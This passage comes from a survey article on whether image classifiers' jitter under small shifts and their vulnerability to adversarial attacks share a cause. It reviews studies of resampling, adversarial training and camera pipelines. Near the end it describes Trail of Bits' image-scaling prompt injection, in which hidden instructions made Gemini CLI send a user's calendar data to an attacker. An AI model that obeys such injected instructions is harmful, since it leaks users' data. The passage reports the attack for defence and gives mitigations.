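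The sampling grid affected the results here. With a stride of two in the first layer, the reset restored an average accuracy of 69% to 82% when the original pixels were 3, 5, 7 or 9 positions apart, but only 0.02%, 27%, 59% and 18% at spacings of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Networks with a stride of three did worst at multiples of three. Bai and colleagues suggest that when the spacing is a multiple of the stride, the filters are always at the same offset from the inserted lattice, and the network learns less clearly that the inserted pixels are constant. Strides can therefore influence which pixels an attack uses, but these results give little evidence about how large an attack has to be.

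None of this conflicts with the padding experiment. Bai and colleagues never measured consistency, so nobody knows whether the inserted pixels made the network's predictions more or less consistent. Their theoretical motivation also concerns a different symmetry, in which swapping a network's hidden units leaves its output unchanged. That symmetry is unrelated to whether a shifted image gets the same label.

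### Choosing a crop by its score

An abrupt choice can prevent jitter, even though abrupt changes cause both failures according to the common-cause argument. Adaptive polyphase sampling, which switches between grids, is one example. Shifman and Weiss apply the idea to whole pictures. Their method scores every possible crop of a certain size, picks the highest-scoring crop among those that beat their eight neighbours, and passes only that crop to an ordinary network. If the camera moves by a pixel, the winning crop is usually still in the picture, so the network receives exactly the same input as before.

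The score doesn't have to locate the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed random filter and takes the remainder after division, so the choice is arbitrary but repeatable. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which compares the centre of the crop with its surroundings.

A counting argument shows how often the choice survives. A picture n pixels wide contains n − k + 1 horizontal positions for a crop of width k, and the same number of vertical ones. Among all the crops that appear under shifts of up to Δ pixels, the ones that appear under every shift make up a share of

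((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

If the winner is equally likely to be at any position, this is also the chance that no shift changes the winner. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, it is (83/87)², or 91%.

DINOv2 did better than this bound. With the Mexican-hat version, the nearest match stayed the same under every realistic one-pixel shift for 95.1% of photographs, compared with 62.4% without crop selection. The label stayed the same for 98.8%, compared with 93.5%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the match stayed the same for only 63%, because the winning crop leaves the picture more often. With crops that wrap round the edge, the method is perfectly stable under whole-pixel circular shifts. The method doesn't handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

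This selection is a discontinuous function of the pixel values. When two crops have almost equal scores, an arbitrarily small change can switch which one is selected and so replace the network's entire input. Shifman and Weiss test only shifts in the main text, not noise added to the pixels, so the selection's effect on attacks must be inferred. The random version takes a remainder, which makes its scores change abruptly, so even faint noise could change its choice. The Mexican-hat score is a smooth sum over thousands of pixels, in which fine noise would mostly cancel.

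The selector passes its chosen crop to the original network, which is not retrained. An attacker could perturb that crop without changing the selector's choice, and the perturbation would still reach the network. Crop selection therefore probably removes most of the jitter under small whole-pixel shifts but leaves most of the adversarial vulnerability.

### Replacing patches with entries from a codebook

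A network with a jump inside it can also do better on altered pictures. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) changed how a vision transformer reads its patches. A separate network turns each patch into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the nearest of the 1,024 entries in a codebook. The transformer receives this entry, called a discrete token, along with a short continuous description of the patch.

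The base-size transformer's accuracy rose slightly on ImageNet, from 78.7% to 79.5%, and more on sketches, from 28.6% to 34.6%. Its error score on pictures with simulated noise, blur, bad weather and compression fell from 53.5 to 46.2. When the researchers instead added continuous features from a network of the same design as the one that makes the tokens, the error score was between 57.6 and 58.7, worse than with nothing added. The gain therefore seems to depend on the features being discrete.

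Tokens alone did even better on sketches, at 39.1%, but their error score on the corrupted pictures was 55.2, slightly worse than the ordinary transformer's. Combining the tokens, which change in jumps, with the continuous description gave the best result on corruptions.

Mao and colleagues describe the tokens as "invariant under small perturbations". That is true only when a patch isn't close to a tie between two codebook entries, because at a tie an arbitrarily small change is enough to swap one entry for the other. An attacker could look for such ties, and a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch, but the study tests neither gradient-based attacks nor shifts. Its results show that a jump in the features need not make a network fragile under ordinary corruptions, but they don't show how such a jump affects adversarial vulnerability.

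### A model of the fly's visual system

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) also compares ordinary disturbances with optimised ones. It uses FlyNet, a simulation of 45,669 neurons whose 1.51 million connections follow a map of a real fly's visual system. FlyNet is shown a simulated object approaching, and a small added network uses the activity of FlyNet's motion-sensitive cells to predict whether the object will hit or miss.

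The decision stayed accurate when the researchers added flicker, shaky motion, noise or fog, but failed when they optimised the pattern on the object's surface to hide a collision. On its own, this contrast is weak evidence against a common cause, because searching for a harmful change nearly always does more damage than making a random one. The optimised patterns were also not necessarily faint, since one of the budgets the researchers show was large enough to repaint a black object completely.

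They attribute the steadiness to averaging over time, because each simulated neuron moves only part of the way towards its current input at every time step. If it moves a fifth of the way, an input that alternates between 1 and −1 produces a response of only about ±0.11, while a constant input of 1 eventually produces a response of 1. Flicker therefore mostly cancels, but a pattern painted on the object does not, because it is there in every frame. Averaging over time can remove one kind of jitter without affecting the optimised attack.

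Garcia-Duran and colleagues also worked out why the patterns are effective. The fly's motion detectors compare the brightness at one point with the brightness at its neighbour a moment earlier. As an object approaches, its details move outwards, so the brightness at one point matches the earlier brightness at its inner neighbour. The optimised patterns reversed this correlation. The same reversal occurs in the reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern swaps black and white between frames and real flies turn the wrong way. Optimising a pattern only to reverse the correlation, without access to FlyNet, lowered the average predicted probability of a hit to about 0.3. Optimising it to strengthen the correlation kept the probability above 0.8.

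Aliasing could cause this reversal, because FlyNet samples the scene at only 721 points and aliased stripes can appear to move backwards, as on the striped shirt. This is an inference, not a finding of the study. Blurring the scene before FlyNet samples it would show whether the patterns depend on aliasing.

The model's steadiness doesn't seem to come from the fly's wiring. Two similar networks without the detailed wiring were more robust to almost every disturbance and attack, although each result comes from a single trained network.

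RAFT is an artificial network that estimates motion by refining its answer in rounds. With twelve rounds instead of one, it was more resistant to attacks that used its gradients, but more vulnerable to shaky motion and fog. The extra rounds gave no protection against attacks that didn't use its gradients, so they may only have made the gradients harder to follow. In versions of RAFT whose input was sampled on the fly's coarse grid, the number of rounds had little or no consistent effect.

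## Comparisons across models: do steadier models resist attack better?

If jitter and adversarial vulnerability share a cause, networks whose predictions jitter less should also be harder to attack. Testing this across many networks requires a common measure of jitter. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one with ImageNet-P, which turns each ImageNet test picture into sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames. One kind of sequence slides the picture sideways by one pixel per frame. Seven others gradually change the blur, snow, brightness, rotation, tilt or scale, and two add faint random noise.

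The flip probability is the share of steps from one frame to the next at which the label changes. For m sequences of n frames, it is

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)],

where f(xᵢ,ⱼ) is the label of frame j in sequence i, j runs from 2 to n, and the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Noisy frames don't follow on from each other, so the formula compares each of them with the clean first frame instead.

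The flip rate is this probability as a percentage of AlexNet's for the same kind of change. For example, AlexNet changed its label in 11.0% of one-pixel slides. ResNet-50 had a flip rate of 44 for slides, so it changed its label in about 4.8% of them. Its mean flip rate over all ten kinds of change was 58.0. Like consistency, the flip rate does not depend on whether the labels are correct.

Hendrycks and Dietterich report mean flip rates and ordinary error rates for eleven networks, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.97. The correlation is still 0.96 without AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the two least accurate networks. The steadier networks are mostly the more accurate ones, but they aren't necessarily harder to attack. AlexNet kept more of its accuracy under attack than steadier designs did.

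### Accuracy can create a link or hide one

If jitter and vulnerability each have a correlation of 0.8 with the ordinary error rate, and nothing else links them, they will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, which could instead hide a real link between them.

Model size and training can have similar effects. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradual changes such as a shift towards a cartoon style, larger models were more robust, partly because they were more accurate to begin with. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports that changing only the training greatly improved results on both ImageNet-P and a set of heavily corrupted images.

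*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) controlled for accuracy by predicting each CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on altered data from its clean accuracy. Models with more consistent predictions on clean data tended to do better than predicted, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Steadiness therefore carries information beyond clean accuracy, but this result concerns shifts in the data, not attacks.

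How closely a benchmark score correlates with resistance to attack depends heavily on the benchmark. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlated many benchmark scores with robust accuracy across models. The correlations for engineering benchmarks, which measure performance on practical tasks, were among the highest and the lowest.

Dividing each model's score under attack by its clean score doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance on corrupted images and 30% under PGD, while ZACH-ViT kept 92% and 18%. ABMIL did better on both, as expected if vulnerability and jitter share a cause, but its clean scores were lower on most datasets, and the paper warns that a weaker baseline can inflate these percentages.

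It is more informative to change how a network trains and see whether both failures change.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial logit pairing trains a network on attacked pictures and penalises any difference between its scores for a picture and for the attacked version. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) broke this defence in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless found that it made a ResNet-50 steadier, reducing the average flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

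Jitter can therefore fall a lot without the model gaining much protection against strong attacks. Jitter and vulnerability could still be related, because a margin can grow and remain smaller than the attack budget. If the nearest wrong label moved from one brightness level away to three, an attacker allowed eight levels would still succeed.

Ordinary adversarial training, which makes models harder to attack, also seems to reduce flips. *NoisyMix* (2022) lists an adversarially trained ImageNet model with a mean flip rate of 33.3, or 33.4 without the noise sequences. The model's clean accuracy was only 63.9%, and the trend across Hendrycks and Dietterich's eleven networks would predict a flip rate of about 89 at that accuracy. These figures come from two different papers, but the gap is very large, and it is some of the best evidence that adversarial vulnerability and prediction jitter are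 linked.

However, the model with fewer flips appears to have been less accurate on corrupted images. It was 32.1% accurate on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, while Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures imply about 39% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested whether robustness to attack brings robustness to ordinary image changes, and vice versa. They trained 18-layer ResNets to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs. The table gives each network's accuracy on altered pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The mean covers ten ordinary changes, and the PGD attack has full access to the network.

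| Training | Noise | Blur | Translation | Lower contrast | Mean of ten | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| On all ten ordinary changes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The unchanged mean in the second row doesn't support this, because it averages large gains for noise and blur with large losses for translation and contrast. The mean also depends on which changes it includes. They deliberately kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, and adversarial training would have looked helpful with that mix.

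The last row is stronger evidence against a common cause. Training on ordinary changes made the network much better at handling all of them, including translation, but it still had almost no resistance to PGD.

Differences in margin can explain this asymmetry. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the image in every direction an attacker might use, which also reduces errors under random noise, as the noise-to-margin formula predicts. Training on translated images moves the boundary only in the directions that translations take, which leaves thousands of other directions open to attack. A translation also changes the pixels by far more than a typical attack budget allows, so a larger margin within that budget doesn't necessarily make a model steadier under translation.

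The perturbation budget used in adversarial training explains some of the disagreement between studies. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different L∞ budgets and tested them on corrupted pictures. Accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. Earlier studies had mostly tested publicly available models without adjusting the budget, and many concluded that adversarial training didn't help. Large budgets lower accuracy on clean pictures, which in turn lowers accuracy on corrupted ones.

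On CIFAR-10, networks adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.1 did better even on corruptions roughly ten times that size. On 100 ImageNet classes, though, L2 adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary distortions and rewards similar outputs for them, reached 59.3% without training on attacks.

### Training for steady scores

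Some methods train directly for steadiness. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, start with two neighbouring video frames that look identical. A leading classifier of the time gave "fox" a score of 27% in one and 63% in the other. Their remedy is to make a copy x′ of each training picture x with random noise added, and minimise

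L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′)),

where L₀ is the ordinary training error, D is the difference between the network's two outputs, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The ordinary error uses only the clean picture, because training on noisy pictures directly had made the network worse at its main task.

Zheng and colleagues' stability training raised accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG files from 61.1% to 67.9% and left accuracy on the originals almost unchanged. With mild compression, which is closer to ordinary re-encoding, accuracy rose only from 75.1% to 75.7%. In a separate network for finding duplicate pictures, the share of near-identical pairs with very similar features rose from 76% to 86%. They didn't test adversarial attacks.

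Hendrycks and Dietterich later applied stability training to a ResNet-50, and its mean flip rate fell only from 58 to 57. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) found that stability training with random noise somewhat improved accuracy under one-step attacks. Training with attacked copies instead of noisy ones clearly improved accuracy at every attack strength. They acknowledge that one-step attacks are a poor guide to general adversarial robustness. Stability training therefore reduced jitter very slightly in one study, while the other, which used different networks, did not prove that it reduces vulnerability.

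Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because most of its effect on a model's score cancels out. A penalty can therefore make a model respond very little to noise while it still responds strongly to attacks.

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Semantic Continuity for Deep Learning Models*, use a similar penalty, but their copies differ in brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. They found that such changes could alter a ResNet-50's scores more than replacing the picture with another of the same class. Their penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of scores. In the last row of the table, the copies are instead pictures attacked using ten-step PGD with a budget of eight brightness levels.

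| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.99% | 9.34% | 73.42% | 0.49% |
| With the penalty | 67.01% | 16.01% | 72.01% | 0.94% |
| Adversarial | 63.80% | 44.30% | 55.43% | 8.25% |
| Adversarial, with the penalty | 59.62% | 54.04% | 50.66% | 32.55% |

The penalty also reduced how far the scores moved when brightness, contrast, saturation or hue changed, so both failures fell by these measures. But neither measure is very convincing. Halving all of a network's scores would cut the squared distance to a quarter without changing any labels. An ordinary network should also have almost no accuracy at this attack budget, so the 9.34% suggests that the attack was weak. On ImageNet, the penalty alone protected fewer than one picture in 200 from attack.

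The last row looks much better, but Wu and colleagues note that this version is equivalent to adversarial logit pairing. Others had broken that defence two years earlier, so the increase from 8.25% to 32.55% may not hold under a stronger attack.

### Straighter paths through the features

A smooth video can take a jagged path through a network's features. To measure this, let v₁ be the change in the features from one frame to the next, and v₂ the change over the following step. The curvature is the angle between them,

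c = arccos(v₁·v₂ / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)).

An angle of 0° means that the features keep moving in a straight line, and 90° means that they turn a right angle.

The straightness of a path through feature space affects whether the label can flicker. A classifier's last layer usually computes each score as a weighted sum of the features, so the region where a given label scores highest is convex. A straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so along a perfectly straight path the label might change from "fox" to "dog" but could never flicker back to "fox". Real paths are only partly straight, and curvature ignores the length of each step, so low curvature doesn't rule out flips.

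In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026; first presented in 2023) measured curvature in many trained networks. Every adversarially trained classifier had straighter paths than its ordinary counterpart, and in most of them the paths were straighter than in the raw pixels. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, straighter networks also kept more accuracy under a strong version of PGD. This correlation comes from only a few networks, and for those trained on L2 attacks, the training budget hardly affected curvature, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

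On video clips, the probability of the correct label varied less from frame to frame in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one. This suggests less jitter, but lower confidence could produce the same result. For example, a network whose probability alternates between 0.2 and 0.3 varies less than one that alternates between 0.7 and 0.95, yet only the first might be changing its predicted label. Counting how often each network's predicted label changes on the same clips would show whether the adversarially trained one jitters less.

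A network can become steadier or more resistant to attack without straightening the paths that video frames trace through its layers, which weakens the case for straightness as the common factor. Networks with anti-aliasing blur are steadier under shifts, but they didn't straighten these paths the way adversarially trained networks did. VOneNet, whose first layers imitate the visual cortex, reportedly resists attacks better than a standard network, but its later layers made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels.

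Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, found that training on random noise also straightens paths. They report the accuracy of several ResNet-50s under a very small attack, with an L2 budget of 0.1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary, without random crops or other altered copies | 64.4% | 28.1% |
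| On L2 attacks | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| On weak random noise | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| On strong random noise | 10.6% | 10.2% |

The noise-trained networks lost little accuracy under attack, but the ones in the table were much less accurate than the ordinary network before the attack, and even the better of them was still less accurate during it. The study measured curvature, not label flips, so it doesn't show whether jitter fell.

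Straightness was a by-product of training in these studies, but Niu, Savin and Simoncelli trained for it directly in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024). They made short artificial videos from CIFAR-10 pictures by gradually moving or resizing a crop and changing the colours. One ResNet-18 learned, without class labels, to make its features follow straight paths through these videos. A second learned to give all views of a scene similar features. The researchers then froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on the features of each.

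Niu and colleagues' straightened network was more accurate under random noise and at every L2 attack budget they tried, with little or no loss on clean pictures. The attack, PGD with 500 steps, was thorough by the standards of this literature. Adding a straightness penalty to four existing training methods made each more resistant to noise and attacks. The paper shows these results as curves, without percentages.

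This is the clearest case in which a change not aimed at attacks improved both noise robustness and adversarial robustness. It supports a link between smooth responses and larger margins, but it is weaker evidence about jitter because the study didn't count label flips between frames. The comparison network was trained to keep its features nearly constant under movement, which is closer to the usual idea of steadiness, and it was easier to attack.

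### Averaging over noisy copies at several resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that builds much of this variation into the network's input. It shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise to each version, enlarges them all to the original size and adds noise again. It also applies small random shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The network receives all the versions together, and the defence combines predictions from several of the network's layers instead of only the last.

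The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence combines varied copies of an image, which should make a prediction depend less on the exact pixel grid. It therefore looks like a good test of whether reducing jitter also stops attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence is not highly robust in the worst case. Its apparent strength came largely from gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations still exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. Random changes to the input make the gradient different each time the attacker computes it, so randomness that might steady a prediction can also make a weak attack fail.

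## Observations from cameras, video and image pipelines

Experiments on stored pictures can change one thing at a time, but when somebody photographs a scene twice, the noise, focus, colour processing and compression can change along with the scene's position on the pixel grid. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, without touching the phone. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, labelled one photo "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

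### The same picture through five phones

Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. The phones photographed each picture from five angles, and the same MobileNetV2 model labelled all the photos. The researchers counted a picture as unstable if at least one phone's photo got a correct label and at least one got a clearly wrong label. Accuracy was similar on all five phones, but 14% to 17% of the pictures were unstable.

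They also varied single steps in the processing. The tests of compression and conversion used raw photos from two of the phones.

| What differed | Versions compared | Accuracy | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phone | 5 | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| JPEG quality | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Software that converts the raw photo | 2 | 50.0–54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | not given | 0.6% |

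Average accuracy again hides most of this jitter. In the conversion test, about 9.5% of the photos got a correct label only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop.

JPEG compression is a form of quantisation that describes each small block of pixels as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, more coarsely at lower quality. Rounding pixels to 256 levels is probably too fine to cause much jitter, but JPEG's coarser rounding evidently causes some. Even the 0.6% in the last row seems to come from JPEG, because two of the phones decoded the same files into slightly different pixels. With PNG files, which store pixels exactly, all five phones agreed.

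Converting a raw photo includes filling in colours that individual sensor cells didn't record, so sampling may account for part of the 14.1%. But most of the conversion involves other changes, such as correcting colours and reducing noise. Cidon and colleagues attribute most of the instability between phones to image processing, but when they converted raw photos from two phones with the same software, instability fell by only 11.5% on average. Lenses, sensors, small differences in position and any processing the phones apply before saving a "raw" photo could explain the remaining instability.

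For most unstable pictures, the network had low confidence in both the correct and the wrong labels, so many were probably close to the decision boundary. For a smaller group, the network had high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another. Attacks affect a much larger share of pictures. The one-step attack that Bonnet and colleagues tested fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on more than 90% of pictures, while changing the phone affected about one picture in six or seven.

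Stability training reduced the jitter. When the researchers trained the network to give similar features to Samsung and iPhone photos of the same object, instability between those two phones was 3.9%, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training on Samsung photos. That is a 46% reduction, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 75%. The researchers didn't test whether the steadier network was also harder to attack.

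### Neighbouring video frames

Video frames a fraction of a second apart provide a similar test with moving scenes. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) chose one reference frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after. Four reviewers compared these nearby frames with the reference and rejected about a fifth of the pairs because movement, blur or a change of background made the frames noticeably different.

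The researchers measured accuracy on the reference frames, then counted a video as correct only if the network labelled every similar frame correctly. The table gives both figures for each of their two collections.

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-152, trained further on video frames | 84.8% → 70.2% | 92.9% → 84.7% |
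| VGG-11 | 57.3% → 41.3% | 54.7% → 38.4% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% → 40.8% | 53.6% → 43.2% |

The second figure uses the worst frame, so even a low failure rate per frame can lower it substantially. If failures in 20 neighbouring frames were independent, a rate of about 1.2% per frame would be enough to produce ResNet-50's drop in the first collection. They probably aren't independent, which would make the rate per frame higher.

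The last two rows compare an adversarially trained network with VGG-11, which has similar accuracy on the reference frames. The adversarially trained network lost 13.5 points of accuracy on the first collection and 10.4 on the second, while VGG-11 lost 16.0 and 16.3. Adversarial training may therefore have made the network somewhat steadier on real video. But the two networks also differ greatly in size and design, and each accuracy in the first collection is uncertain by about three points either way, which is enough to explain the 2.5-point gap there.

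Detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them, did no better. One detector's score on a standard measure of both tasks fell from 62.8 to 48.8. Its score for position alone also fell, from 76.6 to 64.2.

It is unclear how much of this jitter comes from sampling, because similar frames can also differ slightly in pose, lighting, blur and compression. Compression is unlikely to be the main cause, since a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures lost 15.6 points in the first collection, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50. Errors were more common in frames further from the reference, as one would expect if gradual changes in the scene contribute. A moving object also shifts on the pixel grid between frames, but Shankar and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately.

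### When training and use process pictures differently

Software differences are easier to isolate. *SysNoise* (2023) tests networks after changing one part of the image pipeline they were trained with, such as the JPEG decoder or the resizing method. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) uses the same approach and stores the finished pixels directly to avoid compressing them a second time.

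The table shows how many points of ImageNet accuracy each network lost in *SysNoise*. MCUNet is a very small network for simple devices, and ViT-Base and Swin-Tiny are transformers.

| Network | Original accuracy | Decoding | Resizing, average (worst) | Colour conversion | 8-bit arithmetic | All changes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4% | 0.4 | 4.0 (9.3) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
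| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 1.0 | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| ViT-Base | 84.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 (0.7) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.3% | 0.2 | 0.4 (1.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Resizing causes MCUNet's largest loss of accuracy, whereas Swin-Tiny's largest loss comes from colour conversion, which doesn't change the sampling grid. These are net losses, so the share of pictures whose label changed could be much higher.

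The tests of resizing also help to separate aliasing from unfamiliarity. Resizing methods with the same name can work differently. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, examined the code of popular image libraries and found that "bilinear" resizing in Pillow averages over a wider area the more it shrinks a picture, which limits aliasing. In OpenCV, bilinear resizing never uses more than four pixels for each new one. Nearest-neighbour resizing simply copies one pixel and filters nothing. *SysNoise* gives these accuracies for a ResNet-50:

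| Resizing in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 75.3% | 72.1% |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Random mixture of methods | 76.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |

A network trained on unfiltered pictures was almost as accurate on them as an ordinary network was on filtered ones. Accuracy fell sharply, from 76.6% to 72.1%, only when a network trained on filtered pictures was given unfiltered ones. Aliasing in the resized pictures therefore did little harm to accuracy when the network was trained on similar pictures. Mixing the resizing methods during training removed most of the loss without removing the aliasing.

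The evidence on adversarial training is less clear. *SysNoise* reports that this training increased the losses for 80% of the types of mismatch, with particularly bad results for decoding and resizing. This counts against a common cause, because if there were one, networks trained to resist attacks should have become steadier. But the paper also reports a conflicting result, which it doesn't reconcile with the first. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 varied less between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points instead of 1.07, although its clean accuracy was 19.2% lower.

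### Adapters for video

In December 2025, Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, presented a way to reduce flicker without retraining the original network. They add small adapters that blend each frame's features with those from earlier frames:

z̃ₜ = βzₜ + (1 − β)z̃ₜ₋₁.

Here zₜ is a feature computed from the current frame, and z̃ₜ is its blended value. A small extra network computes β from the recent frames, so the adapter can blend heavily when the scene is still and respond quickly when it changes. A more complex version also uses features from neighbouring positions, which helps it follow moving objects.

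Blending too heavily would hide real changes. The researchers therefore train the adapters to minimise the error plus λ times the change between successive outputs, and recommend λ below 1/2. Moving one frame's output a distance d from the truth adds d to its error and reduces the changes before and after it by at most d each. The penalty for change therefore falls by at most 2λd, which is less than d when λ is below 1/2, so making a perfect output steadier can't lower the total.

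The adapters worked well in several tasks. In a network that estimates distances from heavily compressed video, they reduced variation between frames from 7.32 to 4.92 on the paper's scale, while the share of estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the truth fell only from 96.4% to 96.1%. In a network that removes noise from snowy video, they reduced the variation from 262 to 59 and made the pictures much more accurate. However, distance-estimation adapters trained on simulated video were harder to transfer to real video.

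Dutson and colleagues focus on natural disturbances rather than worst-case perturbations, and their main experiments include no attacks. They measure variation in pictures and distances, not label flips. As in the fly model, a perturbation present in every frame could survive this blending. Reducing flicker this way therefore gives little reason to expect protection against attacks.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

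Sampling is the weakness that one kind of attack exploits. In the smallest example from *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), a program shrinks a 4 × 4 pixel picture to 2 × 2 by copying one pixel in four. The skipped pixels have no effect on the result, as in Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's toy system, so the large picture can look quite different from the small one. In a large photograph, a viewer may overlook the copied pixels because they are scattered dots, but the small version consists entirely of them.

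Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, found that nearly all the default resizing methods in three popular machine-learning toolkits could be exploited to hide one picture in another, so that the hidden picture appears when the image is resized. They hid a picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other subjects and sent them to commercial image-recognition services. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services identified every one as a sheep or goat. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

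Quiring and colleagues explain the weakness as targeted aliasing. If a resizing method shrinks each side of a picture by a factor β and computes each new pixel from a window σ pixels wide, it reads at most (σ/β)² of the original pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,792 pixels on a side to 224 gives β = 8. Nearest-neighbour resizing, with σ = 1, then reads one pixel in 64, or about 1.6%. Bilinear resizing with a fixed window of two reads at most 6.25%.

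Proper filtering makes the window grow with β. Area resizing, for example, replaces each 8 × 8 block with its average, so every pixel counts equally. With nearest-neighbour resizing, changes confined to the copied pixels are eight times as large, by root mean square, in the small picture as in the original. Averaging can't magnify changes this way, so to make the small picture show something else, an attacker would have to change the large one just as much, and the change would be visible.

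In tests by Quiring and colleagues, an attacker could usually produce the desired small picture even with Pillow's filtered resizing, but every participant in a user study noticed the hidden content in the large one. With the fixed windows of OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed it when the picture shrank by more than a factor of five. Because filtering can leave faint traces that spoil the correct label, the researchers also developed a defence that rebuilds the vulnerable pixels from their neighbours before resizing. Xiao and colleagues had instead suggested restricting picture sizes, removing random rows or columns, and checking whether the spread of brightness values changes too much when a picture shrinks.

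Widely used AI systems still had this weakness in August 2025. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures with hidden written instructions that became readable to the model only after the system shrank them. The security company demonstrated this on several products, including Google's Gemini CLI, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. In Gemini CLI, the instructions caused the system to send a user's calendar data to an attacker, though this also depended on a setting that let the system use outside tools without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture, not the version the model received. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling where possible, showing users the exact picture the model will receive, and requiring their confirmation before sensitive actions.

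These attacks support the idea that adversarial vulnerability and jitter share a cause, but only for this class of attack. If a resizing method copies one pixel in 64, shifting the picture by one pixel changes which pixels are copied, which can cause jitter. An attacker can use the skipped pixels to hide a picture. Filtering before sampling reduces the jitter and makes the hidden picture visible.

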